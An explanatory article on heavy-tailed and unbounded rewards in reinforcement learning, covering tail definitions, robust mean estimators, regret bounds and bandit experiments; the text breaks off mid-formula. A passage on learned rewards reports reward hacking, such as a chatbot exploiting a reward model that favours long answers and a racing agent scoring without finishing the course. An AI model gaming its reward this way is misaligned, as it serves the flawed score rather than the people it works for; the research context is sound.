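# Heavy-tailed and unbounded rewards in reinforcement learning practice

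## What heavy-tailed and unbounded rewards are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and chatbots. Much of the theory assumes that the reward stays within a fixed range, or at least that values far from its average are as rare as they would be under a normal distribution, or rarer. Real rewards can break that assumption. A trading program may lose a year's profit in a day, and a broken sensor may report a distance of several hundred metres inside a small room. The harm such values do depends on how often they occur, how large they get and where they come from.

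### How an agent learns from reward

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then produces a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process. The simplest case has a fixed set of actions and no changing state. Researchers call it a bandit, after the slot machine, and much of the mathematics of extreme rewards began with bandits.

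An agent that looked only at the next reward would be short-sighted, so the usual goal is the return, the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Only about the first 1/(1−γ) steps, here 100, get significant weight. If no reward exceeds R in size, no return exceeds R/(1−γ), so the return stays finite even over an endless run. Without a bound on the rewards, this limit no longer holds, because discounting barely reduces a huge reward that arrives early.

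The value function is the expected return from a state, or from a state and an action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, notes that many algorithms centre on estimating it accurately. They commonly do so with the one-step Bellman update. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then revises its estimate Q(s,a):

Q(s,a) ← (1−η)·Q(s,a) + η·[r + γV(s′)]

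Here η is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, and V(s′) is the current estimate for the next state. Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, start from an undiscounted version of this update that adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried.

The reward enters the bracket at full size. Suppose the estimate for s is 10, with η = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and V(s′) = 10. A reward of 1 makes the bracket 1 + 9 = 10, so the estimate stays at 10. A reward of 1,000 makes the bracket 1,009, and the estimate rises to 109.9. If every later reward is 1, it takes another 22 updates for the estimate to fall to within 10 of its original value. In the meantime, the inflated estimate is used to update the estimates for states that lead to s.

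Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters θ along the average of G·∇log π_θ(a|s). This makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it, so an extreme return produces an extreme step. Many of these methods also train a critic, a network that estimates the value function, and its training has the same problem as the update above.

### Bounds and tails

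A bounded reward has a fixed maximum and minimum, and an unbounded reward lacks one or both. The tail describes how often large values occur, which is a separate property from boundedness. It is the probability P(X > x) that a reward X exceeds a level x, and it can fall quickly or slowly as x grows.

Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, draw the line at the exponential distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than that of any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the condition as

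e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

If the tail shrank at some exponential rate, the product would go to zero for any t below that rate. For a heavy tail, no positive t makes the product go to zero. Nair and colleagues give a slightly more general version that also covers tails that fall unevenly, and they prove it equivalent to the expectation of e^(sX) being infinite for every s > 0. This matters in practice because the standard proofs that a sample average is close to the true mean require that expectation to be finite.

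The normal distribution is unbounded but light-tailed. A reward with normal noise has no maximum, but nobody will ever see a value ten standard deviations from the mean. The exponential distribution also counts as light-tailed, but only barely. The condition as written covers large gains, and applying it to −X covers large losses.

Usage varies between fields. In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) follows finance practitioners in calling any tail thicker than the normal distribution's "fat", including the exponential's. Other writers reserve "heavy-tailed" for distributions with infinite variance. The definition above also includes some distributions with finite variance, such as the lognormal.

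Proofs about learning usually assume a finite moment of order 1+ε rather than the tail condition. This means that the expectation of |X|^(1+ε) is finite for some ε above 0 and at most 1. If ε = 1, the variance is finite, while a smaller ε allows infinite variance but still requires a finite mean. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) used this assumption in place of the usual one that rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails fall at least as fast as a normal distribution's. Zhuang and Sui extended it to Markov decision processes, and *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still uses it, but for losses instead of rewards. Some papers, such as *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Jamieson, 2025), bound the moment of the distance from the mean instead.

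The assumption is weak enough to allow sub-Gaussian rewards and many heavy-tailed ones. It excludes rewards with an infinite mean, but those are a problem for the whole framework anyway, because the value function is an expectation.

### A Pareto reward

The Pareto distribution is the standard example of a heavy tail. With minimum 1 and tail index 1.5, the probability that a reward exceeds x is x^(−1.5), and the density is 1.5·x^(−2.5). The mean is the integral of x times the density, or 1.5·x^(−1.5), from 1 to infinity, which equals 3. The variance is infinite because the integral of x² times the density, or 1.5·x^(−0.5), from 1 to M is 3√M − 3, which grows without limit as M does. The moment of order 1+ε is finite for any ε below 0.5.

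An exponential reward with the same mean of 3 exceeds 10 about as often as the Pareto reward does, 3.6% of the time compared with 3.2%. But the Pareto reward exceeds 100 once in 1,000 draws, while the exponential reward does so only about three times in 10¹⁵.

Those rare draws account for much of the mean. About 81% of Pareto rewards fall below 3, while the 1 in 1,000 that exceed 100 contribute a tenth of the mean. An agent that averages 1,000 rewards has a 37% chance of getting none above 100, in which case its average tends to be near 2.7. It also has about a 3% chance of getting a reward above 1,000, which alone adds more than 1 to the average. The running average declines slowly for long stretches, then jumps upward.

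When rewards have infinite variance, averaging more draws reduces the error slowly. Sums of such rewards come to resemble stable distributions, for which Taleb shows that the typical deviation of a sum of n draws grows as n^(1/α), where α is the tail index. The error of the average is this deviation divided by n, so at α = 1.5 it falls as n^(−1/3). Halving the error then takes eight times as many draws, compared with four times when the variance is finite. For the Pareto distribution, the error falls even more slowly at first and approaches this rate gradually. A single draw differs from the mean of 3 by 2.3 on average, and the convergence rates that Taleb tabulates imply that an average of 100 draws still differs from it by about 0.67. For a normal reward with the same average deviation in a single draw, the difference after 100 draws would be 0.23.

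When data are known to follow a power law, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) recommends estimating the tail index and computing the mean from it, because the estimate of the index is much steadier than the sample average. An ordinary learning agent is not given this information. Its Bellman update is a running average, which a fixed learning rate weights towards recent rewards, so the estimate keeps jumping throughout training. The main theoretical remedy for this is robust mean estimators, which limit the influence of single draws.

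### Four sources of extreme reward

The same large number can reach an agent for quite different reasons, and what to do about it depends on the reason.

One is noise. Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward for stopping close to a shelf, and its distance sensor occasionally gives a wildly wrong reading even though the robot did nothing unusual. Zhuang and Sui list image noise, audio noise and localization errors among the heavy-tailed signals of real systems. If the errors average to zero, more visits to the same state will bring the estimate closer to the true value, at the slow pace just described.

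Rewards can differ in scale between tasks without being heavy-tailed. In the Atari video games that researchers use as a benchmark, a point in Pong counts as 1, while a single event in another game can add hundreds to the score. Each game's rewards may cause no problems on their own, but problems arise when one learning algorithm has to handle both games with the same settings. Multiplying every reward in a game by the same positive constant does not change the best policy, so in principle the agent does not need the difference in scale.

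Some large payoffs are rare but real. For example, a slot machine might have two levers, one that pays 1 on every pull and one that pays 1,000 on one pull in a hundred and nothing otherwise. The second lever pays 10 per pull on average, ten times as much as the first, so its rare payoff is the most important thing for an agent to learn. But an agent that pulls the second lever fifty times has a 61% chance of seeing only zeros.

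Learned rewards can also contain errors. Chatbot developers often train a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgements, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Kwa and colleagues write this proxy reward as the true utility plus an error term. For example, if the reward model overrates long answers, a rambling reply can get a top score. Hand-written rewards can fail in a similar way, and Kwa and colleagues cite an agent in a racing game that ran up a high score without completing the course. Unlike sensor noise, which changes from one reading to the next, a reward model's mistake is usually repeatable, since the same answer gets the same wrong score each time. Training steers the agent towards the mistake, and collecting more scores from the same model does not correct it.

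A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Reward clipping, the usual practice on Atari, replaces every change in score above 1 with 1 and every change below −1 with −1. It would also limit the effect of the robot's faulty sensor. On the slot machine, however, the jackpot lever appears to be worth 0.01 per pull after clipping, while the dull lever is still worth 1, so the agent learns to prefer the wrong lever. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its rewards were clipped. The opposite approach, returning repeatedly to wherever a very high reward once appeared, is sensible with a jackpot but is likely to lead to reward hacking with a faulty reward model.

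To estimate the mean reward accurately, Zhuang and Sui truncate rewards, setting to zero any whose size exceeds a threshold. They contrast this with clipping, which practitioners use to keep neural network training stable. Their threshold rises as the agent gathers data, so a genuine large reward eventually counts in full, whereas a fixed clip always reduces rewards above its limit.

Someone reading a reward log often can't tell which source produced a large value, because a glitch and a jackpot can both be recorded as 1,000. To tell them apart, the reader needs to know how the reward was generated or check it against a second measurement.

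### Bounded on paper, heavy-tailed in range

Strictly speaking, no reward on a finite set of inputs can be heavy-tailed. Such a reward has a maximum, and for any x above it, P(X > x) is zero, so e^(tx) P(X > x) is zero too. This applies to every reward model that takes text of limited length as input, because only finitely many such texts exist. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward "effectively heavy-tailed" if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

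The Pareto reward shows why the looser notion is the useful one. Capping the reward at one million makes it bounded, with a mean of 2.998 and a finite standard deviation of about 63. But a draw hits the cap only once in a billion times, so an agent that sees 1,000 rewards has a one-in-a-million chance of getting one that the cap changes. Its running average drifts and jumps as before, and it would need about 400,000 draws to bring the standard error of that average down to 0.1.

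A reward with only two possible values can cause the problem. Bubeck and colleagues construct one that is zero except for a rare large payoff. In one instance it pays 1,000 with probability one in a million, so its mean is 0.001 and its variance is just under 1. After 100 draws the average is almost certainly zero, but in one run out of 10,000 it is 10 or more, which is at least 10,000 times the mean. Bubeck and colleagues use rewards of this kind to prove that their guarantee for the plain sample average cannot be improved by more than a constant factor under the moment assumption alone.

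The practical effect of a bound depends on where it lies relative to the rewards an agent can reach. Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 rules out a reward of 1,000, but a cap of one million excludes almost nothing that an agent would see in a few thousand ordinary draws. Training can change which rewards the agent can reach, because an agent that searches for high reward may find inputs that random sampling would almost never produce.

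## What theory proves about learning from heavy-tailed rewards

Proofs about extreme rewards address two problems. In some environments, the value function is infinite or undefined, so an agent has nothing to learn. In most, the value function is finite, and the problem is how many samples the agent needs to estimate it.

### When a value exists

The usual proof that an optimal value function exists treats the Bellman update as an operation on value functions. From a guess V, it computes for each state the highest achievable sum of the immediate reward and γ times the average of V at the next state. If rewards are bounded, the update is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different guesses shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its former size. Repeating the update therefore makes every starting guess converge to the same value function.

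With unbounded rewards the largest gap may be infinite, and the argument breaks down. Toda (2023), in *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions*, describes the standard repair, which goes back to Lippman and Wessels. It measures each gap relative to a positive weight κ(s) that grows with the rewards. The proof then works if no reward exceeds a fixed multiple of κ(s) in size and if, for some constant c below 1, every state and action satisfies

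γ · E[κ(s′)] / κ(s) ≤ c.

The weight can grow, but only more slowly than discounting shrinks it. Suppose an investor's reward at each step is current wealth, which grows by 5% a step on average. If the weight is wealth and γ = 0.9, the left side is 0.945 and the value is about 18 times current wealth. If γ = 0.99, the left side is 1.04 and the expected return is infinite.

This condition has to hold in the fastest-growing state, which is stricter than necessary. Toda replaces it with a condition on average growth. Suppose wealth grows by 8% in an expansion and shrinks by 4% in a recession, each equally likely at every step, and γ = 0.95. With wealth as the weight, expansions violate the older condition because 0.95 × 1.08 = 1.026, which is above 1. The average over both phases is 0.969, which is below 1, so a finite value exists. In a standard savings problem, Toda finds that the average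 condition is sufficient and almost necessary.

Weights based on the state can fail to bound rewards that have no lower limit. For example, if a saver's reward is the logarithm of consumption, it falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, whatever the saver's wealth, so no weight based on wealth can bound it. *Unbounded Dynamic Programming via the Q-Transform* (2020) handles such problems by rearranging the Bellman equation.

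All these conditions concern mean rewards that grow from state to state. The value function depends only on the mean reward of each state and action, so heavy-tailed randomness within a state does not change the value if the means stay the same. With finitely many states and actions, finite means are enough for a discounted value to exist, however large a single reward may be.

### The St Petersburg game

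If even the mean is infinite, expected return is not a usable goal. The classic example is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and wins 2^k if that happens on toss k. Each possible k adds 2^(−k) × 2^k = 1 to the mean, so the sum over all k is infinite.

A policy has infinite expected return whether it plays at once, pays a fee of 1,000 first, or gives the agent only a one-in-a-million chance of playing ten steps from now. An agent that maximizes expected return therefore has no reason to prefer one of these policies to another. If the agent can also lose by the same rule, as the bank does, some policies combine an infinite expected gain with an infinite expected loss, and their expected return is undefined.

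Limiting the bank's funds restores the ranking, but the game's value then depends on the limit. The game is worth 11 if the bank can pay at most 1,024, and 41 if it can pay about a trillion. Without a limit, experience does not determine a value either, because the average payoff over n plays grows roughly as log₂ n, typically rising by about 10 between the thousandth play and the millionth.

*Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) notes that the usual robust estimators of the mean are not valid when the mean may not exist, and proposes averaging a series of medians, which always exist. But an agent that uses medians or other quantiles no longer estimates expected reward.

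### Why the sample average fails

Now suppose that the mean and some moment of order 1+ε are finite. The sample average then converges to the mean, but an exploring agent also needs to know how far off the average might be. Because the agent relies on many estimates at once, each one needs an error margin that fails only with a very small probability δ.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the average of n draws exceeds the true mean by at most

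(3v / (δ·n^ε))^(1/(1+ε)),

where v bounds the moment of order 1+ε of the distance from the mean. The trouble is the δ in the denominator. For light-tailed rewards the margin depends on log(1/δ), so extra confidence costs little. For heavy-tailed rewards, a single draw larger than about nη is enough to push the average up by η, and the probability of such a draw falls only as a power of η.

With 10,000 draws of a reward whose second moment is at most 1, the margin is 0.17 at δ = 0.01 but 173 at δ = 10⁻⁸, which makes the estimate useless.

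This matters for upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, a common family of exploration methods. The agent adds the error margin to each action's estimated mean and picks the action with the highest total. Rarely tried actions have wide margins, so the agent keeps returning to them until it has enough data to rule them out. These algorithms commonly set δ to shrink as 1/t² at step t. With finite variance and the sample average, the margin after s draws of an action is then t·√(3v/s). Since s cannot exceed t, the margin is at least √(3vt), which grows without limit. Zhuang and Sui conclude that an agent using valid margins of this kind ends up exploring at random.

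### Two estimators that work

The truncated mean limits the damage from single draws. In the version that Bubeck and colleagues analyse, it works as follows:

1. Choose δ, and a bound u on the expectation of |X|^(1+ε).
2. Give draw number t the threshold B_t = (ut / log(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)).
3. Replace the draw with zero if its size exceeds the threshold.
4. Add up the results and divide by n.

With probability at least 1−δ, the estimate exceeds the true mean by at most

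4u^(1/(1+ε)) · (log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)),

and a matching bound holds in the other direction. The threshold balances two errors. A threshold of B removes up to u/B^ε from the mean, while the draws it lets through can move the average by something of order B·log(1/δ)/n. The formula for B_t keeps these errors about equal. In the example with 10,000 draws, the margin is 0.09 at δ = 0.01 and 0.17 at δ = 10⁻⁸.

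The median-of-means estimator takes a different route:

1. Split the draws into k equal blocks, with k about 1 + 8·log(1/δ).
2. Average each block.
3. Take the median of the block averages.

In the median-of-means estimator, one enormous draw can distort only the average of the block it falls in. Bubeck and colleagues show that each block average is too high by more than a certain margin with probability at most 1/4. The median is too high by that margin only if at least half the block averages are, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of blocks. The error depends on n and log(1/δ) in the same way as the truncated mean's error, but with larger constants. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) traces the method to Nemirovsky and Yudin (1983) and states that no estimator can improve on its rate by more than a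 constant factor across all distributions with the same moment.

The truncated mean needs little memory and computation, but the user must supply u and ε. It also truncates around zero, so adding the same constant to every reward can change which action the agent picks. The median of means avoids both problems, but the agent has to store block averages and recompute them as the number of blocks changes. Catoni's estimator has better constants, but the guarantee that Bubeck and colleagues use requires finite variance, and the agent must store every draw.

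Neither method distinguishes noise from a real jackpot. The slot machine lever that pays 1,000 on one pull in a hundred pays 10 on average. After 1,000 pulls with δ = 0.01, the median of means uses 37 blocks of 27 pulls. About three quarters of the blocks contain no jackpot, so the estimate is almost certainly zero. That error of 10 is within the theorem's margin, which is about 95 at that point. The truncated mean, given ε = 1 and the correct u of 10,000, discards any jackpot before pull 461, so its estimate after 1,000 pulls averages 5.4. Both estimates approach 10 with enough data, but for the first thousand pulls the ordinary average is the better guide.

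The theorems also take the rewards themselves as correct, so robust estimators do not remove a reward model's repeatable errors.

### The cost in regret

Theorists usually measure learning by regret, the total mean reward that an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. Bubeck and colleagues put robust estimators into a UCB algorithm for bandits. A lever whose mean is Δ below the best one then adds regret of order (v/Δ)^(1/ε) · log n over n pulls. With finite variance this is of order (v/Δ) · log n, so an agent that uses a robust estimator instead of the plain average learns about as fast as if rewards were bounded.

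When the variance is infinite, detecting small differences between levers takes far more pulls. For Δ = 0.1 and v = 1, the factor multiplying log n is 10 at ε = 1, 100 at ε = 0.5 and 10²⁰ at ε = 0.05. Bubeck and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same dependence on Δ, so no algorithm can improve that dependence.

In a Markov decision process, the agent also has to learn the transition probabilities. For this setting, Zhuang and Sui started from UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps error margins for every mean reward and transition probability. It finds the most favourable environment within those margins and follows the best policy for it. When the number of visits to some state and action has doubled, it recomputes everything. Their version, Heavy-UCRL2, changes only the reward estimates and their margins. With S states, A actions and T steps, its regret is at most of order

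DS√(AT) + (SAT)^(1/(1+ε)),

leaving out logarithmic factors. D is the diameter, the average number of steps the quickest policy needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect.

They also adapted Q-learning, which applies the Bellman update directly, for tasks with fixed-length episodes. The resulting algorithm, Heavy-Q-Learning, truncates the reward in the update, with a separate threshold for each state and action, and adds a larger exploration bonus. Median of means is unsuitable here because the agent would have to reprocess its whole history at every step.

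Zhuang and Sui construct, for any algorithm, an environment in which regret is at least of order (SA)^(ε/(1+ε)) · T^(1/(1+ε)). Heavy-Q-Learning matches this lower bound in S, A and T, whereas Heavy-UCRL2 has a worse dependence on S and A when ε is below 1.

When rewards are bounded, the transition term DS√(AT) is larger than the reward term, and many analyses treat rewards as known. With heavy-tailed rewards, the reward term is larger. Each transition either happens or doesn't, so it can be recorded as 0 or 1, and the error in its estimated probability falls as 1/√n regardless of the rewards. The error in an estimated mean reward falls only as n^(−ε/(1+ε)), which is slower for any ε below 1. Over a long run, transition errors add about √T to regret and reward errors add about T^(1/(1+ε)).

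| ε | T^(1/(1+ε)) at T = 10⁶ | The same, per step | Draws needed to halve a robust estimate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 4 times as many |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 8 times as many |
| 0.05 | about 520,000 | 0.52 | about 2 million times as many |

The last row is relevant because Zhuang and Sui set ε to 0.05 in their experiments.

The smaller ε is, the sooner the reward term becomes the larger of the two terms in the Heavy-UCRL2 bound. With 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, the terms are equal after about 25 million steps at ε = 0.5 and about 50 at ε = 0.05. These figures are rough because they ignore constants and logarithms.

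Some of these guarantees are also vacuous at realistic scales. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over T steps cannot exceed T, but the Heavy-UCRL2 bound does once SA is larger than T^ε. For a million steps, that threshold is 1,000 when ε = 0.5 and about 2 when ε = 0.05.

The bounds in T are for the worst environment at each run length, and regret can grow much more slowly in a fixed environment. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret grows only as log T if the loss distributions stay fixed and the agent knows the transition probabilities. If an adversary changes the losses between episodes, the same algorithm has regret of order T^(1/(1+ε)). When the agent has to learn the transitions, they obtain regret of order log² T under an extra condition on the losses.

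### Larger state spaces

Bounds that grow with the number of states are useless when an agent rarely sees the same state twice. In *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) replace the table of states with d known features and assume that mean rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them.

Their algorithm fits the rewards by adaptive Huber regression. Ordinary regression penalizes the square of each error, so one huge reward can dominate the fit. The Huber loss is quadratic up to a threshold and linear beyond it, which limits the influence of any single draw. The threshold adapts to the noise and to how much data the agent already has about similar actions. Over K episodes of H steps, regret in the worst case is of order

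dH·K^(1/(1+ε)) + d√(H³K),

again leaving out logarithms, and Huang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. The number of features has replaced the number of states, but the exponent that ε controls is the same as before.

Huang and colleagues' method also improves on truncation when there is little noise. A reward that is always 100 has a second moment of 10,000, so a truncated mean has a wide margin even though there is no uncertainty. Their bound depends instead on distances from the mean, and its main terms vanish when rewards and transitions are deterministic.

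*Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2023) analyses a method closer to everyday practice. The method estimates a linear value function with one-step updates and caps the size of each update, changing the cap during training. It needs on the order of η^(−1−1/ε) samples to reach an error of η, or η^(−1/ε) if no feature is redundant. At ε = 0.5, halving the error takes up to eight times as many samples.

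Neither proof covers deep neural networks, which learn their own features during training. Zhuang and Sui built a neural-network version of their method, but they support it with experiments rather than a theorem.

### When the agent does not know the tail

Most of these algorithms take ε as an input, and many also need the moment bound u. Both numbers describe rare events, about which an agent has hardly any data. *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues, 2023) proves that, without further assumptions, an algorithm lacking either number cannot match the worst-case regret of one that has both.

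They then nearly match it under an assumption called truncated non-positivity, which requires that, for the best lever and any threshold M, the rewards larger than M in size average to zero or less. Rare losses on the best lever must therefore at least balance its rare gains. That may suit a problem where every reward is a loss, but it rules out a best lever whose advantage comes from an occasional very large reward.

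*Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) removes the assumption. Its algorithm cycles through all K levers for a little over K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) pulls in total, estimates each lever's mean reward with a median of means, and plays the lever with the highest estimate from then on. It uses neither ε nor u. For a fixed number of levers, its regret grows as T^((3+ε)/(3(1+ε))), up to logarithms. At T = 10⁶ this factor is 10,000 for ε = 1, about 46,000 for ε = 0.5 and about 640,000 for ε = 0.05. An agent that knows the tail has a factor roughly ten times smaller for ε = 1 and five times smaller for ε = 0.5.

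Genalti and Metelli also prove that some such penalty is unavoidable. A lever that has given small rewards so far may still give a rare, enormous one, and an agent that doesn't know how rare or how large that reward might be must keep trying the lever. An algorithm that does this more often does better in the worst case but worse in easy ones. No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T for all values of ε at once.

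To see what these rates can mean in practice, suppose the algorithm has a million pulls to divide between the jackpot lever and a lever that pays 1 every time. It tries each lever about 6,600 times and splits the results into 338 blocks of 19. More than 80% of the jackpot lever's blocks contain no jackpot, so the median across its blocks is zero, and the algorithm commits to the lever that pays 1 for the remaining 987,000 pulls. With a hundred million pulls, the blocks are about 300 pulls long and nearly all of them contain a jackpot, so the algorithm correctly chooses the jackpot lever.

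These results are for bandits. For Markov decision processes, Zhuang and Sui assume that ε is known, as do Huang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' algorithm for known transitions takes both tail parameters as input.

### Heavy-tailed regret from light-tailed rewards

Most of the bounds above concern expected regret, which is an average over many hypothetical runs. Regret in a single run can be far higher, even if every reward is light-tailed. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) studied algorithms with the lowest possible expected regret, which grows as log T. They prove that for normally distributed rewards, among others, the probability of regret above x falls only as about 1/x, up to x of order T. Expected squared regret grows roughly as fast as T or faster.

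The usual cause is that the best lever's first few rewards are low, so the algorithm ranks it as inferior and rarely tries it again. An efficient algorithm pulls a lever it ranks as inferior only about log T times, so about log T low rewards are enough to sustain the mistake. The probability of that many low rewards is exponentially small in log T, which means it shrinks only as a power of T. Overrating a bad lever for the whole run is much less likely, because it would take unusually high rewards on a number of pulls proportional to T, and the probability of that is exponentially small in T.

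With win-or-lose rewards, the tail of the regret is lighter but still a power law. For one standard algorithm, Fan and Glynn's formula implies that the probability of regret exceeding x falls as x^(−1.3) if the two levers win 60% and 50% of the time, and as x^(−3.3) if they win 90% and 50%. If the best lever's rewards vary more than the algorithm is designed for, even expected regret can grow as a power of T. Extra exploration helps with both problems. Exploring 1+b times as much lowers the tail probability to about x^(−(1+b)), but raises expected regret.

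Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend the analysis to rewards that are bounded or have a bounded moment of order 1+ε, with ε known. They give upper bounds on the probability of large regret. For rewards that take finitely many values, these bounds match the lower bound exactly.

Exploring more makes an agent less likely to settle on the wrong lever, but the right lever is still the one with the highest mean reward. A lever that gives 10 on most pulls and loses 5,000 once in a thousand has a mean of about 5, so an agent that minimizes regret will learn to prefer it to a lever that always gives 4.

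## Small experiments on exploration under extreme rewards

Regret bounds cover the worst case over many environments, so they give little idea of how a particular agent goes wrong. Small simulated problems show this better because the experimenter chooses every reward distribution, knows which option is best, and can rerun the problem with dozens of random seeds.

### Two opposite mistakes

Consider three levers, the second of which is the jackpot lever from earlier:

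| Lever | Payoff | Mean per pull | Chance of no payoff in 20 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 every time | 1 | 0% |
| B | 1,000 on one pull in 100 | 10 | 82% |
| C | 1,000 on one pull in 2,000 | 0.5 | 99% |

A greedy learner tries each lever 20 times and then always pulls the one with the highest average reward so far. In 82% of runs, lever B gives no reward in its 20 tries. Its average is then zero, so the learner never pulls it again, which lowers its expected reward by 9 per pull for the rest of the run.

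Lever C can cause the opposite mistake. In about 1% of runs it pays out during the trial, and its average jumps to 50. Without another win, that average stays above 1 until the thousandth pull. There is a 39% chance of a second win before then, which would prolong the mistake. If lever A is the alternative, the learner pulls lever C about 2,000 times on average and loses about 1,000 in total. A learner that drops lever B loses that much in 110 pulls.

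The second mistake does less harm because a learner keeps testing a lever it overrates and neglects one it underrates, as in Fan and Glynn's analysis. Some random exploration helps, but slowly. If the learner picks a lever at random on 1% of steps, on average it tries lever B once every 300 steps and waits 30,000 steps for a jackpot.

Faster forgetting helps the learner leave a worse lever sooner, but it also makes the learner more likely to abandon the best one. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, a first jackpot raises the estimate from 0 to 100, and 44 zeros in a row bring it back below 1. The learner then stays on lever C for only 44 pulls after a lucky win. But lever B has a 64% chance of giving no reward in the 44 pulls after a jackpot, so the learner will often abandon the best lever even after winning on it.

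### The hot stove effect and the boring areas trap

A learner can underrate an option and then avoid it even without jackpots or heavy tails. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described this in people and organizations and named it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They show that any process that repeats what has worked is biased against risky and novel options, even if nobody involved dislikes risk. Slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias, but it also means staying longer with options that really are bad.

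*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) proves that the bias remains even if a bad impression only makes the learner sample an option less, rather than abandon it. Suppose a learner pulls lever B 20 times, then 180 more times if it has seen a jackpot and only 20 more times if it hasn't. Its final average across many runs is 6.7 instead of 10, because after a disappointing start it collects less new data to correct its estimate. The paper also cites laboratory experiments on individuals and a study of field data that uses the effect to explain how much risk executives take.

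Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues call the problem the boring areas trap in *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They call an area boring if its rewards are low on average and hardly vary. Their simplest example has two levers. The left one always gives a reward of 0, and the right one gives 1 on average with a standard deviation of 2.5. They started 100 Q-learning agents with accurate estimates, so all of them began on the right lever. All 100 eventually switched to the left lever and stayed there.

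With a learning rate of 0.05, the running estimate of the right lever's reward fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so a run of low rewards eventually takes it below zero. The agent then switches to the left lever, where it always receives zero and has no reason to switch back, so its estimate for the right lever stops changing. This explanation assumes that the agents compared immediate rewards. The update rule printed in the paper also adds 0.95 times the best current estimate. With that term, the left lever's estimate would shrink with every zero until it fell below the right lever's, and the agent would switch back. The simulation presumably left that term out.

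Vivanti and colleagues propose measuring the spread of rewards during an initial period, then adding symmetric noise wherever the spread is small, so that all areas become about equally variable. Mean rewards stay the same, but an agent on the left lever now gets occasional runs of low rewards that send it back to the right lever. With the added noise, most of the 100 agents ended up on the right lever. In a driving simulator, the scheme also lengthened the drives of a car that learned from camera images, whereas adding the same noise everywhere shortened them.

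The measuring period is a weakness when rewards are rare, because if lever B gives no reward during that period, the scheme records no spread for it and treats it like a broken lever. Vivanti and colleagues point out that reward clipping makes the trap harder to enter, because it steadies the estimate of the variable option, but also harder to leave.

### Experiments with heavy-tailed noise

The rewards in those experiments have finite variance. Zhuang and Sui instead tested their algorithms with symmetric stable noise with a tail index α of 1.1, close to the value of 1 at which the mean ceases to exist. At scale 1, this noise exceeds 100 in absolute value about once in 265 draws. Averaging a million draws only reduces the error to 28% of that of a single draw.

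The experiments used two small environments with known best policies. In SixArms, an agent starts in a central state and can move to six outer states. One outer state gives an average reward of 1.2 with slight normal noise. The other five have noise from a stable distribution, and the best of them gives an average reward of 2. In DoubleChain, the agent chooses between two short corridors. The first ends in a reward that stays close to 0.5. The second ends in a reward with a mean of 1 and noise from a stable distribution, but the states on the way there give slightly negative rewards.

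Over 30 seeds and half a million episodes in each environment, Heavy-UCRL2 and Heavy-Q-Learning earned clearly more than ordinary Q-learning and posterior sampling. Posterior sampling draws a plausible environment from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it, assuming normally distributed noise. Both competitors earned more at the start, but then settled on a poor policy and never found the best option. Zhuang and Sui attribute this to fragile sample averages and error margins too narrow for the noise. They also tried the original UCRL2 with margins wide enough to be valid, but it explored almost at random, as the theory predicts, and they left its very poor results out of the comparison.

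Their third experiment used a neural network. DQN, short for deep Q-network, is a version of Q-learning in which a network estimates the value of each action. Heavy-DQN adds a truncation threshold of

(C·n)^(1/(1+ε)),

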